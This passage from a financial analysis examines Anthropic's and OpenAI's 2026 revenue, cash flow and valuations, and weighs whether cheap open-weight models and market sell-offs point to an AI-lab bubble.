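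Anthropic's cash flow is much easier to interpret. Its operations brought in $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026, after using $1.5 billion in the same period of 2025. It spent only $482 million on equipment and other long-lived assets, which left free cash flow of about $3.45 billion. By the end of September, operating cash flow for the year had reached $6.6 billion, so the third quarter added about $2.7 billion despite the reported operating loss. That is close to the adjusted operating profit of $2.5 billion, which suggests the adjusted figure is a reasonable guide to cash, although it leaves out the cost of stock-based pay to shareholders.

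By June, Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion in total and still had $131.7 billion, so it had used up less than $10 billion of investors' money. A business that needed constant subsidies to sell its product would have used up much more.

But cash and short-term investments hardly changed over the third quarter and stood at $131.9 billion at its end. Most of the cash from operations went out again, on equipment or something else. Tully notes that Anthropic has begun to buy chips for data centres that other companies operate, which would put far more of its future spending outside operating cash flow. Investors who follow only operating cash flow could then miss much of the cost of staying at the frontier.

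### What is known about OpenAI

OpenAI has filed confidentially for a share offering but has not published a prospectus, so the available figures come from press reports and analysts. They put its 2025 revenue at $13.07 billion and its operating loss at $20.92 billion, which means it spent about $34 billion, or $2.60 for every dollar of revenue.

Anthropic had similar losses relative to revenue at a similar stage. Excluding $6 billion in stock awards, OpenAI's operating loss was about 114% of revenue in 2025. Anthropic's adjusted figures, which also exclude stock awards, show a loss of 159% of revenue in the first half of 2025 and a profit of 10% in the first half of 2026. OpenAI's large losses in 2025 are therefore weak evidence about what it will earn once its revenue is several times higher.

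Sources disagree about how much OpenAI's revenue has grown. *Anthropic's IPO filing reveals where OpenAI could have the upper hand* (Forlini, 2026) described it as accelerating in late October, but in early December Fortune carried a report that OpenAI's growth was stagnating. Press accounts put OpenAI's run rate near $50 billion from September to November, while on 26 November Parekh gave a run rate of about $70 billion for OpenAI and $81 billion for Anthropic.

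The two figures for OpenAI's annualized revenue, $50 billion and $70 billion, may differ because one scales up an unusually good week and the other an average month, or because one includes revenue that OpenAI shares with partners. One of them may also be wrong. At $50 billion a year, OpenAI earns about $12.5 billion a quarter, well below Anthropic's $17.0 billion in the third quarter. At $70 billion, it earns about $17.5 billion a quarter, slightly more than Anthropic.

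Futurum Group points out that Anthropic's revenue also looks larger beside OpenAI's because Anthropic includes the cloud company's share of cloud sales, while OpenAI does not. Anthropic has not said how much of its revenue this affects. Under the generous assumption that half of its sales went through cloud companies and they kept 30% of that money, excluding their share would reduce its $81 billion run rate to about $69 billion.

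Anthropic would then still be well ahead of OpenAI if OpenAI is at $50 billion, and about level with it if OpenAI is at $70 billion. Anthropic's run rate would drop to $50 billion only if cloud companies kept 38% of all its revenue, which is implausible. Growth rates are safer to compare than levels, because how revenue is counted hardly affects them unless the share of sales through cloud companies changes.

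### Why OpenAI may have stopped growing

If the lower figures are right and OpenAI's run rate stayed near $50 billion for two months, its growth slowed sharply. Revenue had been growing about threefold a year, a pace that would have added about 20%, or $10 billion, in two months.

OpenAI's price cuts are one obvious cause. Between July and late September, the price of a million output tokens fell from $30 for GPT-5.6 Sol to $10 for GPT-6 Sol, and OpenAI cut Luna's price even more. Suppose token sales made up $15 billion of the $50 billion, and customers paid 40% less on average without using more. OpenAI would lose $6 billion in revenue, so its total would stay flat even if subscriptions and advertising grew by 17%.

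But something also caused the price cuts, so they don't rule out the other explanations. The table lists the evidence each explanation would leave in OpenAI's internal records, and what outsiders can already see.

| Explanation | What OpenAI's records would show | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap models | Sales by the token fall as work moves to open-weight models, while subscriptions hold up | Open-weight models gained share of both tokens and spending on Vercel's gateway |
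| A better rival | Customers leave for Anthropic or Google without getting a much lower price | Gemini passed a billion monthly users, but Rippling moved towards OpenAI |
| A weak release | Growth changes soon after a release and recovers with the next one | GPT-6 Astra was well received |
| Customers' budgets | Tokens per customer rise while spending per customer stays flat | Anthropic's growth slowed too, but did not stop |

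A weak release explains Anthropic's third quarter better than it explains OpenAI's autumn. OpenAI's stall would have begun just as it released Astra, which Mowshowitz cites as one reason for Anthropic's troubles. Astra cost twice as much per input token as the previous flagship, so customers could have liked it and still bought little, but that would be a problem of price or budget rather than quality.

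A better rival is a more plausible explanation for the stalled revenue among consumers than among businesses. ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users in late September and "more than 1.2 billion" in December, so its audience seems to have grown little while revenue stalled. Google's Gemini app was growing quickly at the time. Most of the businesses named as examples moved toward OpenAI. Rippling shifted coding work to OpenAI, and Sacra notes that the legal software company Spellbook moved much of its model spending there after Anthropic released a competing product. Customers won with deep discounts may add much less to revenue than to use. If OpenAI's share of a customer's work triples but its price halves, its revenue from that customer rises by only half.

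If customers were running out of money for AI, growth should slow at every supplier at about the same time. Anthropic's slower growth fits this explanation, but it still added $15 billion to its run rate between July and October. Customers who were short of money would probably not have spent that much more with the more expensive lab.

On the available evidence, slower growth in ChatGPT's audience and OpenAI's own price cuts seem to be the most likely causes of the stall. Direct competition from open-weight models probably explains little of it, because much of OpenAI's revenue comes from ChatGPT subscribers, few of whom would consider running Kimi K3 instead. The models' indirect effect could be larger, since OpenAI may have cut prices partly to keep developers from switching to them.

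OpenAI could test this with data it already has by comparing customers whose contracts fixed their prices with customers who paid the new list prices. If spending stalled in both groups, the price cuts weren't the main cause. It could also check where a sample of customers sent the work they moved away from OpenAI, and whether subscriptions slowed at the same time as per-token sales. Outsiders will learn something from revenue and token use after 17 November, when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra at a lower price. A quick rise in revenue would suggest that customers had been waiting for a better or cheaper flagship, while a rise in token use alone would suggest that budgets were limiting their spending.

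Two months is also a short time. Parekh's $81 billion for Anthropic in late November is barely above Sacra's $80 billion for the end of October, and nobody called that a stall. (The two figures may well describe the same month.)

### The companies closest to the commodity case

If frontier labs are heading towards thin margins, companies that already sell cheap models should have thin margins now. Zhipu AI and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and their prospectuses provide some evidence, although the figures are from 2025 and predate the models that made both companies better known abroad.

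| Company | Period | Revenue | Gross margin | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu AI | First half of 2025 | 191 million yuan (about $27 million) | 50% | 2.36 billion yuan (about $330 million) |
| MiniMax | First nine months of 2025 | $53 million | 23% | $512 million |

Zhipu AI's average covers two businesses with very different margins. It earned most of its revenue by installing models on customers' own computers, with a gross margin of nearly 60%. Its gross margin on selling access to its models over the internet, which is what OpenAI and Anthropic mostly do, was close to zero. Chinese labs and cloud companies had been undercutting one another's prices for more than a year, and a margin this low is roughly what we would expect if the commodity argument is right.

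MiniMax is a less clear case. Its sales to developers had a gross margin of about 70%, but its consumer apps, which brought in most of its revenue, barely covered their costs. A cheap supplier can evidently earn a good margin on each token and still lose a lot of money because it doesn't sell enough tokens to pay for research. Much of MiniMax's net loss was a non-cash accounting adjustment like Anthropic's, but its adjusted loss was more than three times its revenue.

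These companies were also small. Moonshot AI, which is private, had annual recurring revenue of around $300 million in June 2026. Anthropic took in that much about every 40 hours in the third quarter. Even if every dollar the Chinese labs earned had come from Anthropic's customers, the loss would have been hard to notice. Cheap models can still hurt the American labs by forcing prices down or by attracting customers who run the models without paying the developers, but neither effect appears in a Chinese lab's revenue.

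Zhipu AI and Moonshot have probably improved their position since then. Both won demanding work on Vercel's gateway in July at prices far above DeepSeek's, and Zhipu AI kept its price unchanged when it released GLM-5.3. If their next accounts show high margins on sales over the internet, that would suggest that even makers of open-weight models can avoid commodity pricing for a while, at least when their newest model is clearly better than other companies' models.

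Hosting companies are a purer test because they sell identical weights. Fireworks, an American host, offers Kimi K3 and promises to process requests only in the United States and keep no data, a promise another host could easily match. But Fireworks is privately owned and publishes no accounts. Google Cloud does publish results, and its operating margin was 36% in the third quarter of 2026, but it sells much besides models. According to Patience, CoreWeave, which rents out computing capacity, was having a difficult autumn because of its borrowing costs. Those are a different problem from thin margins on tokens.

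Meta may be the clearest example of a company willing to charge nothing for a model. In October it released Muse Wonder, a closed frontier model, and three days later it published the weights of Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters. Patience notes that Meta makes no money directly from either, and that the free model will be good enough for many of the customers the paid one would need. Meta can afford this because advertising covers its costs.

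## What share prices and valuations imply

A lab's share price depends on what investors expect it to earn over many years. In early December 2026, investors valued Anthropic at about $2.2 trillion, or about 27 times its annualised revenue, and OpenAI was trying to raise money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Both valuations are justified only if the labs eventually earn profits many times larger than any they have reported. Share prices also react quickly to news about cheap models, but so much other news moves them that a one-day fall is weak evidence about the effect of cheap models.

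### After DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

Taboga compared share prices around the releases of DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 and Kimi K3 in July 2026. This table shows some of the changes.

| Share or index | R1, 24–27 January 2025 | K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| PHLX chip index | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Amazon | +0.2% | −3.0% |
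| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Zhipu AI | No figure | −35.1% |
| MiniMax | No figure | −17.1% |

The broad indices fell by almost the same amount after R1 and K3, but different companies lost most. Taboga therefore argues that R1 was news about the cost of AI, while K3 was news of one more supplier, which was worst for small labs selling similar products.

Meta's shares fit this explanation fairly well. Meta buys huge numbers of chips and also develops models, so it stood to gain if models needed fewer chips but lose from another competitor. But Zhipu AI and MiniMax listed only in January 2026, so nobody knows how far their shares would have fallen after R1. K3 also replaced Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 as the top open-weight model, which may explain much of the fall in Zhipu AI's share price. Moonshot was reportedly seeking a valuation of about $30 billion, roughly 100 times its annual recurring revenue.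 Investors would probably not have paid that if they expected all model makers to end up with commodity margins.

Economists usually try to remove the effect of general market movements from such comparisons:

**abnormal return = actual return − β × market return**

β measures how strongly a share normally moves with the market. Taboga does not adjust for it, but a rough adjustment strengthens his argument. If Nvidia normally moves 1.5 times as much as the Nasdaq 100, it should have fallen about 4.5% after R1 and 4.7% after K3. Its actual fall was 12.5 percentage points larger than that after R1, but no larger after K3.

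Even this adjustment can't show that either model caused the falls, because it doesn't remove news specific to chip companies, such as the wider fall in chip stocks in July. Taboga also warns against treating the falls as an upper limit on a model's effect, since unrelated good news may have hidden part of it. The results also depend on the choice of dates, which Taboga made with the help of market commentary written after the fall. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January, but prices moved mainly a week later.

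### The sell-offs of autumn 2026

Late on 3 December, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue had stayed at about $50 billion for two months, nearly 20% below its internal target. AI shares fell sharply the next day. Deutscher's *Nvidia, OpenAI earnings revelations send tech stocks lower* (2026) reports that CoreWeave, which rents computing capacity to OpenAI, fell 12%. Its competitors Nebius and IREN each fell 11%, and Broadcom and AMD fell about 8%. The Nasdaq Composite lost 2.4%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026).

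Nvidia fell 7.8%, but Semafor had reported that the company would probably miss a deadline for filing its quarterly accounts, and senators had questioned its chief executive the day before about the suspected diversion of its chips. The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026) attributes the day's fall mainly to the late filing and also to OpenAI's revenue. CoreWeave's fall is somewhat better evidence about OpenAI, though its competitors fell nearly as far.

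Anthropic's shares rose 4%. If investors had concluded that cheap models were eroding every lab's business, Anthropic's shares should have fallen too. Investors may instead have thought that OpenAI was losing to other labs. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) mentions the poor reception of OpenAI's latest model, Anthropic's strength among business customers and a popular new model from Google.

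AI shares had been falling for weeks. *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the Nasdaq Composite dropped 5.5% on 5 November, to about 12% below its October record. The PHLX chip index lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (24/7 Wall St., 2026). In *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble*, Landymore (2026) blames worries about AI spending and about tighter regulation after the Democrats won the midterm elections. Doubts about whether AI spending will pay off could include worries about competition from cheap models, but the price changes don't show how much each contributed.

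### How a lab's trouble reaches its suppliers

Steve Eisman, an investor known for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis, worries most about what the labs have promised to pay for infrastructure. *“钱”途未卜？* (卓 and 陈, 2026), a Global Times article, reports his warning that if either OpenAI or Anthropic struggled to meet its commitments, the damage could spread through the whole supply chain. He also thinks the American economy depends so heavily on AI investment that a problem with that investment would probably cause a recession.

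Borrowing makes the companies that own data centres especially vulnerable. Suppose a company borrows $8 billion of the $10 billion it spends on a data centre for a lab. If doubts about the lab reduce the data centre's value by 10%, the company still owes $8 billion, so its shareholders' stake halves from $2 billion to $1 billion.

Chipmakers have a different problem, because their sales depend on how fast computing capacity grows. Suppose a lab with 100 units of capacity plans to buy chips for another 50 next year. If it buys only 25 because its own sales are disappointing, its capacity still grows by a quarter, but its chip orders are half of what it planned.

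Whether suppliers suffer depends on why the lab is in trouble:

| What happens | Frontier labs | Chipmakers | Cloud companies | Users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models need much less computing | Serving gets cheaper, but so does competing | Lose unless use grows enough to compensate | Need fewer chips, but may charge less | Pay less |
| A near-frontier open-weight model appears that needs as many chips | Lose pricing power | Gain if use grows | Gain a model to host | Pay less |
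| Customers move from one lab to another | One loses, another gains | Little change | Depends on whose capacity each lab rents | Little change |
| Customers want less AI than expected | Lose | Lose | Lose | May pay less because of spare capacity |

Cheap open-weight models can therefore hurt labs while helping nearly everyone else, since running them still takes computing power. But chipmakers may not benefit. Roughly three-quarters of Anthropic's spending on computing in the first half of 2026 seems to have gone to research. If competition removed the profits that fund such research, chipmakers would lose those orders, and customers would have to use much more AI to make up for the lost orders.

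### What investors are paying

Anthropic listed on 19 November 2026 after selling 980 million shares at $83 each. The table shows how much the price moved in the first two weeks. The prices come from Slashdot's *Anthropic Tops $2 Trillion Market Cap After IPO Debut* (2026), the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) and 快科技's *Anthropic上演大反转* (2026).

| Date | Share price | Value, assuming 18 billion shares |
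|---|---|---|
| Offer price | $83 | $1.5 trillion |
| 19 November, first trade | $111.50 | $2.0 trillion |
| 19 November, close | About $97 | $1.75 trillion |
| 25 November, low | $73.85 | $1.3 trillion |
| 3 December, close | $121.04 | $2.2 trillion |

News reports give very different values for Anthropic at almost the same share price. On 3 December ABC Bourse's *Anthropic s'envole de plus de 9%* (2026) put it at nearly $2.2 trillion, while 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价上涨6.3% 创上市以来新高* (2026) put it at $1.57 trillion. These values imply about 18 billion and 13 billion shares. The higher share count probably includes shares that Anthropic will have to issue later, for instance to employees and holders of convertible notes. It is better for judging the price, because those people will share in future profits too.

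Anthropic's share price rose 64% in six trading days after 25 November, adding about $850 billion to the company's value. Its prospects are unlikely to have improved that much in a week. 快科技 attributes the swings partly to the small number of shares available to trade. The offering sold only about 5% of the company's shares, so a fairly small group of enthusiastic buyers could set the price for the whole company.

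OpenAI has no share price yet, and investors have been resisting the valuation it asked for. In September it sought $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion or more, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk*. It later cut this to as much as $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, and had secured about $11 billion by early December. Landymore adds that in September OpenAI gave investors an annualised revenue figure nearly $20 billion lower than the one it had given a month before. This may explain why some analysts still put its revenue near $70 billion.

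Forlini reports that OpenAI has $130 billion in cash and expects to use up $45 billion in 2026. At that rate, the money would last almost three years. But OpenAI's computing commitments are far larger than its cash, so it will probably need to raise more.

### Working backwards from $1.75 trillion

One way to test a valuation is to ask what profit would justify it. Fortune (2026) reports that companies in the Nasdaq 100 trade on average at about 25 times the profit expected for the coming year. At that ratio, Anthropic's value at the end of its first day of trading requires

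**annual profit = $1.75 trillion / 25 = $70 billion**

The revenue needed to earn this depends on the net margin, which is profit after all costs and taxes as a share of revenue.

| Valuation | Profit needed | Revenue at a 25% net margin | Revenue at a 10% net margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's funding round, $1.25 trillion | $50 billion | $200 billion | $500 billion |
| Anthropic's first close, $1.75 trillion | $70 billion | $280 billion | $700 billion |
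| Anthropic in early December, $2.2 trillion | $88 billion | $352 billion | $880 billion |

Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $81 billion in late November. To justify a valuation of $1.75 trillion, it would need 3.5 times as much revenue at a 25% margin, or nearly nine times as much at 10%. OpenAI, with annualised revenue of $50 billion, would need four times as much at a 25% margin, or ten times as much at 10%, to justify its own valuation.

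Cheap models could hurt frontier labs' valuations most by lowering their profit margins. If Anthropic reached $280 billion in revenue but competition held its net margin to 10%, it would earn $28 billion. At 25 times profit, it would be worth $700 billion, 60% less than its first-day valuation, even though its sales had more than tripled.

The calculation so far assumes that Anthropic earns the required profit almost immediately. Investors who have to wait expect the company's value to grow in the meantime. If they require a yearly return of r and receive no dividends, the profit needed in n years is

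**annual profit = $1.75 trillion × (1 + r)ⁿ / 25**

The next table uses the 9.74% required return that Aswath Damodaran, a valuation expert at New York University, applies to Anthropic. It also shows how fast revenue would have to grow from $81 billion a year.

| When Anthropic is worth 25 times its profit | Profit needed | Revenue at a 25% net margin | Revenue at a 10% net margin |
|---|---|---|---|
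| Now | $70 billion | $280 billion | $700 billion |
| In 5 years | $111 billion | $446 billion (41% growth a year) | $1.1 trillion (69% growth a year) |
| In 10 years | $177 billion | $709 billion (24% growth a year) | $1.8 trillion (36% growth a year) |

The multiple of 25 also depends on an assumption about growth. If a company pays out all its profit and that profit grows at a steady rate g forever, its shares are worth 1 / (r − g) times next year's profit. With r at 9.74%, a multiple of 25 implies growth of about 5.7% a year. With no growth, the multiple falls to about 10, and Anthropic would need about $170 billion a year in profit to justify $1.75 trillion. A company with many years of rapid growth ahead could justify a multiple well above 25.

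Interest rates also affect share prices. If investors required a return one percentage point higher, the multiple would fall from 25 to 20 and the shares would lose a fifth of their value, even if the business had not changed. Ten-year US government bonds yielded about 5% in early December, and investors expected the Federal Reserve to raise rates again. Some of the autumn's losses may therefore have had little to do with AI.

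Anthropic projects revenue of $190–200 billion in 2028, people familiar with its finances told the Reuters reporter Wang (*Exclusive-Anthropic IPO valuation hinges on $190-200 billion 2028 revenue forecast, sources say*). At a 25% net margin, that would produce a profit of about $49 billion. Someone who bought shares at a $1.75 trillion valuation and wanted a yearly return of 9.74% would then need them to trade at about 43 times profit. So even if Anthropic meets its forecast, that return would depend on investors in 2028 still expecting a lot of growth.

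### The case that it is a bubble

Eisman thinks language models have no lasting advantage because customers can easily switch between them, and that cheap alternatives make it harder for labs to hold their prices. The labs have nevertheless signed contracts that only make sense if revenue keeps growing rapidly. On this view, share prices reflect expectations of both high growth and high margins, and competition could take away either.

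Cape Fear Advisors calculate what a buyer would earn over ten years after paying $2 trillion for Anthropic. They assume that after 2027 its revenue grows as fast as Alphabet's did in its best decade. If Anthropic takes in $82 billion in 2027, the buyer earns 2.2–4.5% a year, less than from a government bond. If it takes in $193 billion, the buyer earns 11.4–13.9% a year. The $82 billion figure looks too pessimistic, since it would mean almost no growth from the current run rate. The $193 billion figure looks too optimistic, since Anthropic's own projection doesn't reach that level until 2028.

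*'Most ridiculous IPO of 2026'* (Dina, 2026) reports that the research firm New Constructs argues a $2 trillion valuation requires Anthropic to earn twice as much as Nvidia by 2035, and that the company may be worth only $144 billion. Anthropic had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, so this estimate would value the rest of the business at about $12 billion, less than Anthropic's quarterly revenue. That is plausible only if its computing contracts become a severe financial burden.

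### The case that it is not

The best evidence against a bubble is that Anthropic's sales and cash flow are real and growing very quickly. A buyer at a $1.75 trillion valuation needs revenue to grow 41% a year for five years at a good margin, and it grew 47% in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Investors have also been selective, which is unusual in a bubble. They paid less for Anthropic's shares at the offering than its bankers first hoped, and many refused OpenAI's terms.

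Damodaran makes the most careful case for valuing Anthropic near its offering price. 智通财经's *“幼儿园小朋友”要冲万亿营收？* (2026) reports that he values the company at $1.48 trillion, assuming that revenue reaches about $1 trillion by 2036 with an operating margin of 27.5%. *The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives* (Damodaran, 2026) lists customers' moves to cheaper open models among the reasons for Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter, and notes that the company's claim that customers will stay has not yet been fully tested.

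He also put Anthropic's operating loss for the first half of the year at over $8 billion, more than ten times the actual figure, apparently because he missed one of the charges related to its convertible notes. The error hardly affects his valuation, since most of the value comes from profits in the 2030s.

Those distant profits are very uncertain. Damodaran's estimates of 2036 revenue range from $200 billion in his worst case to $1.5 trillion in his best. If the company's value is proportional to revenue, it is worth about $0.3 trillion in the worst case and $2.2 trillion in the best. His analysis supports the offering price of $1.5 trillion, but the early December price is justified only if the outcome is close to his best case.

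A Fortune (2026) article reports a more optimistic figure, Anthropic's claim that its potential market is worth $30 trillion a year. One per cent of this would be $300 billion in annual revenue, enough to justify a $1.75 trillion valuation at a 25% margin. But the market's dollar value depends on prices. If competition cut the price of AI work by 90% and customers bought no more of it, the market would be worth only $3 trillion.

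Phalippou (2026), in *Anthropic at $1.4 Trillion?*, rejects all such calculations, arguing that nobody can predict the AI industry even five years ahead. He jokes that the difference between a valuation of $1 trillion and one of $1.5 trillion probably comes down to whether one assumes permanent growth of 3% or 3.5%. At Damodaran's required return, raising the growth rate from 3% to 3.5% would increase the value of the distant profits by only about 8%. Assumptions about revenue and margins matter far more, and Damodaran's scenarios for revenue alone differ by a factor of more than seven.
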